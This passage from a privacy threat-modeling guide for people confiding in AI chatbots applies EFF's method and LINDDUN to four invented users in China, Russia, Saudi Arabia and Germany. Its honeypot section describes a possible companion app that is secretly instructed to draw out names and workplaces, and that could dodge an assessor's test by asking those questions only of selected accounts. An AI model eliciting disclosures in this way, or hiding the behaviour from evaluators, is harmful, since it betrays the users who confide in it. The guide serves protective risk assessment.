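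EFF's *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), a one-page version, puts likelihood before consequences. The older order, with consequences first, is safer for intimate disclosures. A gay man in Saudi Arabia who starts by deciding that a search is unlikely may never consider that he could face the death penalty.

The guide's question about allies covers other people better than most methods do, since the guide notes that a threat to one person may affect those around her. But it suggests agreeing with allies on what to share, and people whom a user describes to a chatbot usually can't do that because they don't know the conversation exists.

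### LINDDUN

LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, starts from the system. The analyst draws a diagram of where data go and checks each part for seven types of threat. The examples here apply these threat types to chatbots.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example with an intimate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting separate pieces of data | Two chats a year apart turn out to concern the same affair |
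| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A phone number names the writer |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute words to someone | The log prevents a user from denying what she wrote |
| Detecting | Learning that someone is involved, without seeing content | A brother notices a companion app on her phone |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The provider stores chats it no longer needs |
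| Unawareness and unintervenability | Leaving people uninformed or without control | A partner can't delete what a user wrote about her |
| Non-compliance | Departing from laws and standards | The provider trains on chats without the required consent |

The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* observes that most companies think mainly of data disclosure and non-compliance. Both matter here, but so do the threats they neglect. One is proof of who sent a message, which protects customers in banking but can be used to convict a chatbot user.

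Liao, Bellemans and colleagues extended the method to generative AI in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026). They reviewed the research literature and analysed a company's personnel chatbot, in which they found 127 privacy threats. They also sorted the leaks described in the literature into six attacker models. In the one most relevant to companions, the system gets users to reveal more than it needs, perhaps by asking "Can you be more specific?" Only 13% of the papers they reviewed dealt with this, while 45% dealt with users extracting data from the system.

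None of the six attackers is a government that can give the provider orders. An analyst can add one, but the method does not prompt her to. The non-compliance type may even mislead her, because a Chinese provider can endanger a user by obeying the law.

The version of LINDDUN for generative AI also neither prescribes a protection against a threat nor helps to choose between several, as Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Right Tool for the Job*. They add that the original LINDDUN did suggest protections, but only for each broad type of threat and not for its specific causes. They cite a count of reusable privacy designs in which 59 concerned processes, such as informing users, and 19 concerned the data themselves. A clearer consent form does not help a user who fears the police, because she needs her data hidden or deleted.

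### Lithuania's warning about Chinese chatbots

*The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges*, a warning from Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD), covers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Much of it concerns censorship. It also lists the personal data DeepSeek collects, including query texts, documents, device data and information linked to a Google account. It states that Chinese law entitles the government to data held by technology companies, and mentions the exposure of DeepSeek chats described earlier.

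All of this supports caution, but VSD describes no case in which a Chinese agency read someone's chats. As an intelligence service, it may know more than it publishes, but its published warning rests on an inference from the law. The Russian Interior Ministry's warning about ChatGPT has the same gap, because it describes real data collection by a foreign company but not how the data is used. Either warning is a good reason to check where a log is stored.

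VSD also treats all personal data alike. It doesn't identify which disclosures would hurt whom, so it can't help a user decide whether to stop using DeepSeek entirely or only for some subjects.

### The honeypot argument

In espionage, a honeypot is a lure, typically a lover, used to draw secrets out of a target. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that companion apps could work as thousands of digital honeypots. Users become attached to a companion and tell it things nobody else knows. Soldiers and officials with security clearances may find one especially attractive, because their employers discourage them from discussing work with friends or family. An unknown developer could hide a malicious app among the many imitations of popular ones. The writer's companion asked "So what do you do?" on its first morning, before the writer had checked who owned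 the app.

Even according to the article, nothing indicated that the most popular apps were exploitative, and no honeypot app appears to have been confirmed since. The argument is therefore about what someone could build, and it is more convincing for some targets than for others. A security service that can order a domestic provider to hand over its logs gains little by creating its own app. An app aimed at foreign officials or exiles would be more useful, because the service can't command their providers, but it would have to persuade them to install the app.

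Even a careful user would struggle to recognise such an app from its behaviour. Liao and colleagues list hidden instructions to solicit more information than necessary as one way a system can collect too much. But a sympathetic companion also asks follow-up questions. If a user writes that an official humiliated her, "Which official?" could be a sympathetic reply or an attempt to collect information. An assessor could pose as a user and count how often the app asks for names and workplaces, but a developer could defeat that test by turning on the extra questions only for selected accounts.

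China's rules on companion apps prohibit generating content that induces users to reveal state secrets, trade secrets or personal information, according to Latham & Watkins. This may restrain commercial developers, but the regulator seems unlikely to enforce it against a security service. For most users, the app's purpose matters less than where its logs go, because an honest app that stores everything gives an agency with access to the logs nearly the same record as a honeypot would.

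### How to grade likelihood

The four users below are invented. For each, the table grades how likely someone is to obtain the disclosure by a particular route. The grades only rank the routes, because nobody has the data to estimate percentages.

- Low means that the adversary has no particular reason to look for this user, or faces an obstacle that it would rarely overcome.
- Medium means that it has a reason and a workable route, but something could well stop it.
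- High means that it has both and little stands in its way, or that a rule makes the step automatic.

Evidence of past use has a separate row because a route can be open and tempting without anyone having documented its use. A route can therefore have a high grade even when evidence of its past use is weak.

### A woman in Chengdu

One user is a 29-year-old woman who lives with her parents and has never been in trouble with the police. Most nights she tells a Chinese companion chatbot that she is depressed. She also curses the district officials who had her parents' shop demolished.

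The prosecution of Alien Chat's developers shows that Chinese authorities sometimes read such conversations. According to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the app had 116,000 registered users, and the court relied on a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, an average of 83 each. It found obscene material in 3,618 of those chats. The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half. The users faced no charges. The case is good evidence that the authorities can obtain companion chats in bulk, but not that they were interested in what any individual user had confided.

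Police researchers have also looked for ways to get conversation records. In *Retrieving Cloud Conversation Records of Xiaomi Smart Speaker*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute, call such records potentially critical evidence. They report that encryption and restricted access often hinder retrieval from the manufacturer's servers, so they developed their own technique. This suggests that getting the records is not always as simple as the Cybersecurity Law's duty of assistance makes it sound.

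The chatbot's replies, as well as her own words, could draw attention to her anger. According to Latham & Watkins, a companion may not generate content that harms the nation's honour and interests. Providers will need filters to prevent this. If the chatbot agreed with her about the officials, its reply might trigger a filter and get the conversation flagged, even though she had done nothing illegal.

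Observers disagree about what the Chinese authorities want from such rules. Yolanda Ma, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks they are trying to balance the interests of providers, users and the guardians of minors. China Media Project, which put eleven increasingly worrying questions to DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie, reads one clause from the internet regulator as intended to prevent social instability rather than to protect any individual's health. If that is right, the authorities would be more interested in despair combined with anger at officials than in despair alone.

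| | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The secret | Depression, and anger at particular officials |
| Who wants it | Her parents, who would be frightened by it; local police, if she ever protested |
| The routes | The provider calls her emergency contact: high if she writes about suicide. A parent reads her phone: medium. Police demand her log: low |
| Strongest evidence that each route is used | The companion rules require the call, but no published figures show how often providers make it. Companion users commonly fear that relatives will see their chats. A court used thousands of companion chats, but against developers |
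| The barrier chosen | A trusted friend as emergency contact, a phone passcode her parents don't know, and no officials' names or local details in the chats |
| What remains | The provider's record of her depression, linked to her phone number, and everything she has already written |

The grade for a police demand is low because the police have no reason to pick her out from the many people who are angry at officials. The grade does not depend on the absence of known cases, and the law would not stop the police if they became interested in her.

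She keeps the companion because losing it might hurt her more than the record does. She can vent her anger to the friend or to an offline model that saves nothing, though a small Chinese model may answer with the government's position. She also needs the friend in case the companion disappears. Siu, Osawa and Yang report in *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* that ByteDance and other companies have eliminated AI companions. They describe a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who had been relying on one in Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot app.

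The advice would reverse if she petitioned the government about the shop and the police summoned her. They would then have a reason to request her log, and the grade would rise to high. Officials could also dismiss her complaint as a symptom of her depression. She should then stop confiding in the companion and look for support from people, even if it is harder to find.

### A man in Moscow

On 1 March 2026, a 25-year-old man asks Alice, Yandex's assistant, how to avoid military service. He has second thoughts and deletes the chat on 1 April. The dates below apply only if Russia's rules for organizers of information dissemination cover Alice, which is unconfirmed.

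| Date | What may still exist |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | The chat is gone from his screen, but the company may have to keep the text |
| 1 September 2026 | The longest storage period for the text ends, six months after he wrote it |
| 1 March 2029 | The storage period ends for the record that he sent a message and for information about him |

A chat that he deleted after one month can therefore leave a record for 36 months. The question itself might be kept as long if the separate rules for large network owners apply to it. Deleting the chat on the first day would not have shortened either period. He will be 28 when the 36 months end, and Russian men can be conscripted until they turn 30.

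The assessment leaves out a claim that spread online in November 2026, that hackers had stolen recordings from Alice, including background conversations picked up by mistake by smart speakers and request histories tied to accounts. Lenta.ru reported that the claim was false, but that doesn't reduce the risk from the FSB, because an officer with an official connection doesn't need to break in.

| | Assessment |
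|---|---|
| The secret | His intention to avoid service, and any method he mentioned |
| Who wants it | The military enlistment office and the FSB |
| The routes | The FSB searches the provider's data or takes a copy of its database: medium. Police examine his phone: low until he ignores a summons |
| Strongest evidence that each route is used | The FSB demanded access to Yandex's smart-home data in 2025, and in another case it used intercepted browsing against a reader. No reported draft case relies on a chatbot log or on chats found on a phone |
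| The barrier chosen | A lawyer in general practice, consulted in person, with an offline model for background |
| What remains | The question he has already asked, and whatever record of it the company must keep |

The FSB has the motive and the legal powers. The grade is only medium because Yandex was still refusing the connection in June 2025 and nobody outside knows whether it has since agreed to it. If it has, the grade should be high for a man the enlistment office is already looking for.

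An offline model alone would protect him poorly, because conscription rules change, the model can't look up the current ones, and a wrong answer about a deadline could put him in the army. DeepSeek is more current and too common in Russia to attract notice, but the FSB could still try to infer the topic from his internet traffic. A lawyer who also handles divorces and leases would give better advice, and he wouldn't need to explain the visit.

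Now suppose he is a student who only wants to know how to apply for a lawful deferment. He will soon give the enlistment office the same facts on a form, so he doesn't need to hide them from it. A Russian assistant with current information is better than an offline model here, as long as he checks the answer with the university and shares only what he would put in the application.

### A gay man in Riyadh

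He talks to ChatGPT about his boyfriend. His family does not know about the relationship, and Saudi courts can punish same-sex relationships with penalties up to death. The consequences are severe enough that he has reason to take precautions even against routes graded low.

American providers hand over conversations when American courts order it. Court Watch, a news site that follows US court filings, describes a search warrant requiring X to provide details of a man's prompts to its chatbot Grok. The man had allegedly used them to create more than 200 sexual videos of a woman without her consent. The OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026) records that chatbot conversations increasingly appear in civil and criminal cases. These cases involve US courts and investigators, so they don't show that a Saudi demand would succeed. A Saudi demand aimed at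 a man's sexuality should fail the human rights condition in OpenAI's policy.

虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the Florida murder-threat case, explains that OpenAI reports threats against other people to the authorities but not self-harm. Under that policy, OpenAI does not report him to the police if he writes that he wants to die, but it might tell the FBI if he writes that he will kill the cousin who is blackmailing him. The Brazilian case shows that the FBI may pass such a report to another government. The report would be about the threat, but the chat would also reveal what the cousin knows.

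| | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The secret | His sexuality, and his boyfriend's |
| Who wants it | Relatives, a blackmailer, the police |
| The routes | Someone opens his phone: medium. A Saudi demand to OpenAI: low. An insider at the company: low |
| Strongest evidence that each route is used | Police in neighbouring Qatar reportedly made LGBT people unlock their phones, which Qatar denies. No Saudi demand for chatbot logs is known. A US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent |
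| The barrier chosen | Temporary chats with memory off, regular deletion of older chats, a long passcode without face or fingerprint unlocking, and an email account that only he can open |
| What remains | Copies at OpenAI for up to 30 days, anything it must keep longer, his boyfriend's phone, and anyone able to force him to unlock his own |

His phone gets a medium grade because several people around him have a motive to open it, and doing so needs no technical skill or legal process. The passcode stops a curious cousin but may not stop a police officer who can detain him, so he should not keep the chats on his phone. He should start the deletion routine now, because deleting everything after a threat looks like concealment.

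He can keep using an American chatbot because the provider's distance and policy lower his risk, and nobody can infer anything about him from seeing ChatGPT on his phone. An offline model that saves no history would remove even the copy the provider keeps for 30 days, but it would give him less capable support, and he would still have to protect the phone.

This advice would be wrong if he also ran an anonymous account mocking the royal family. The state would then have a reason to use an insider against him, as it did in 2015 when Saudi agents inside Twitter looked up the details of anonymous accounts, and OpenAI's policy would not help. He should in that case keep both subjects out of every cloud service and use only the offline model.

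### An exile in Berlin

One user left China after organising protests and now discusses them with DeepSeek in Chinese, along with his loneliness and his sister's unhappy marriage. What he writes could hurt his sister and mother, who still live in China, where the police can visit them at short notice.

Chinese authorities already take an interest in people like him. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) discusses an intelligence operation that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic suspected that the operation was based in China, was aligned with the government and had misused Claude. The report links the case to wider concerns about the monitoring of politically sensitive people. Chinese law also claims authority over conduct abroad. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) notes that the new ethnic unity law can, at least on paper, make anyone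 who undermines ethnic unity liable, citizen or not. Neither source shows the police reading DeepSeek logs, but both make it more plausible that they would want to.

His chats could also leak without any agency's involvement. According to Москва 24's *Переписки пользователей с китайским ИИ DeepSeek оказались доступны через поиск* (2026), conversations that users had shared through DeepSeek appeared in search results in July. If he once sent a friend a link to a chat about his sister, he should assume that strangers can find it.

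| | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The secret | His contacts and plans, and his sister's marriage |
| Who wants it | Chinese police and state security |
| The routes | They obtain the log from DeepSeek: high. A shared chat or a leak exposes it: medium. They search his relatives' phones: medium |
| Strongest evidence that each route is used | None for the log beyond the law and interest in exiles. Shared chats appeared in search results, and an exposed database contained chat histories. Chinese law lets state security officers inspect devices, but no known case concerns chats about an exile |
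| The barrier chosen | The same model, run on his own laptop in Berlin |
| What remains | The old log in China, and anything his relatives write about him |

The grade for the log is high because the authorities have a reason to look for him in particular, the company must cooperate, and nobody has to tell him. It would be low for a Chinese student in the same city who has never attended a protest and asks DeepSeek for recipes, though VSD's warning would give both men the same advice.

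Running a Chinese model on his laptop protects him because the danger comes from the server. He could also use a cloud service outside China that can't read the chats it stores. When he leaves DeepSeek, deleting his chats in the app and writing nothing further there is safer than sending the company a formal erasure request. If the company asked for proof of identity, his reply would link his passport to a log that might until then have carried only a pseudonym.

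He has little control over what his relatives tell chatbots. His mother may tell a Chinese companion chatbot how much she misses him and when he last called, and she has no reason to think this is informing on him. If they have a safe way to talk, he can ask her not to use his name or discuss his work. Warning her through a Chinese messaging app would do more harm than good.

A trip to China to see his mother in hospital would reverse this advice. The laptop would become his main risk, since officers could open it at the border and read the saved chats. During the trip, a cloud account outside China would be safer than the local model, provided he signed out before leaving, carried a device that had never held the chats and did not log in while he was there.

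### Common errors

Assessors who treat a legal power as proof of its use tend to give advice that asks users to give up too much. If China's assistance duties meant that police read every companion chat, the woman in Chengdu would need to give up her only nightly support immediately. The forensic researchers' difficulties with Xiaomi's servers show that wanting a record, having a right to it and obtaining it are separate steps. The same legal power justifies the exile leaving DeepSeek, because his adversary also has a reason to use it.

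The number of known cases depends heavily on how much a country's courts disclose, so other assessors are wrong to conclude that a service is safe because they find no cases. The United States would look like the most dangerous country discussed here for confiding in a chatbot if the only measure were known prosecutions that used a person's own chatbot logs. Americans know about the Grok warrant because an affidavit became available and journalists read it. The public learned about the 12,495 Shanghai chats because prosecutors put the developers on trial. If police had instead used those chats to recruit informants, there would have been no trial to report.

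Protecting the content of a conversation also doesn't hide the identity attached to it. The exile may have chosen a pseudonym but signed in with the Google account he uses for everything else. Encrypted storage doesn't hide an account's phone number or network address from the provider. Investigators can also use the text of a conversation to find the writer. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* uses the term "reverse search" for a US warrant that sought whoever wrote two ChatGPT prompts. If a user sends a friend a memorable exchange, its text could be used to start such a search.

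Finally, following advice can make the person it is meant to protect more conspicuous, so a good safeguard is often something that many of the user's neighbours already have on their phones. A VPN and a foreign chatbot might draw more attention to the woman in Chengdu than her complaints would. The icon of a support app for gay men would reveal the Riyadh user's sexuality to anyone who saw it, while ChatGPT's icon would not. The man in Moscow could commit an offence by dealing with a conscripts' group that Russia has banned as "undesirable".

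The assessment can be the most revealing document, because it records the user's secret, who wants it and how they could still get it. EFF suggests that some readers may want to destroy their list of adversaries after planning. Neither the adviser nor the user should ask a cloud chatbot for help with the assessment. The adviser should fill in the table on paper, face to face with the user, leave out the user's name, and burn it afterwards.
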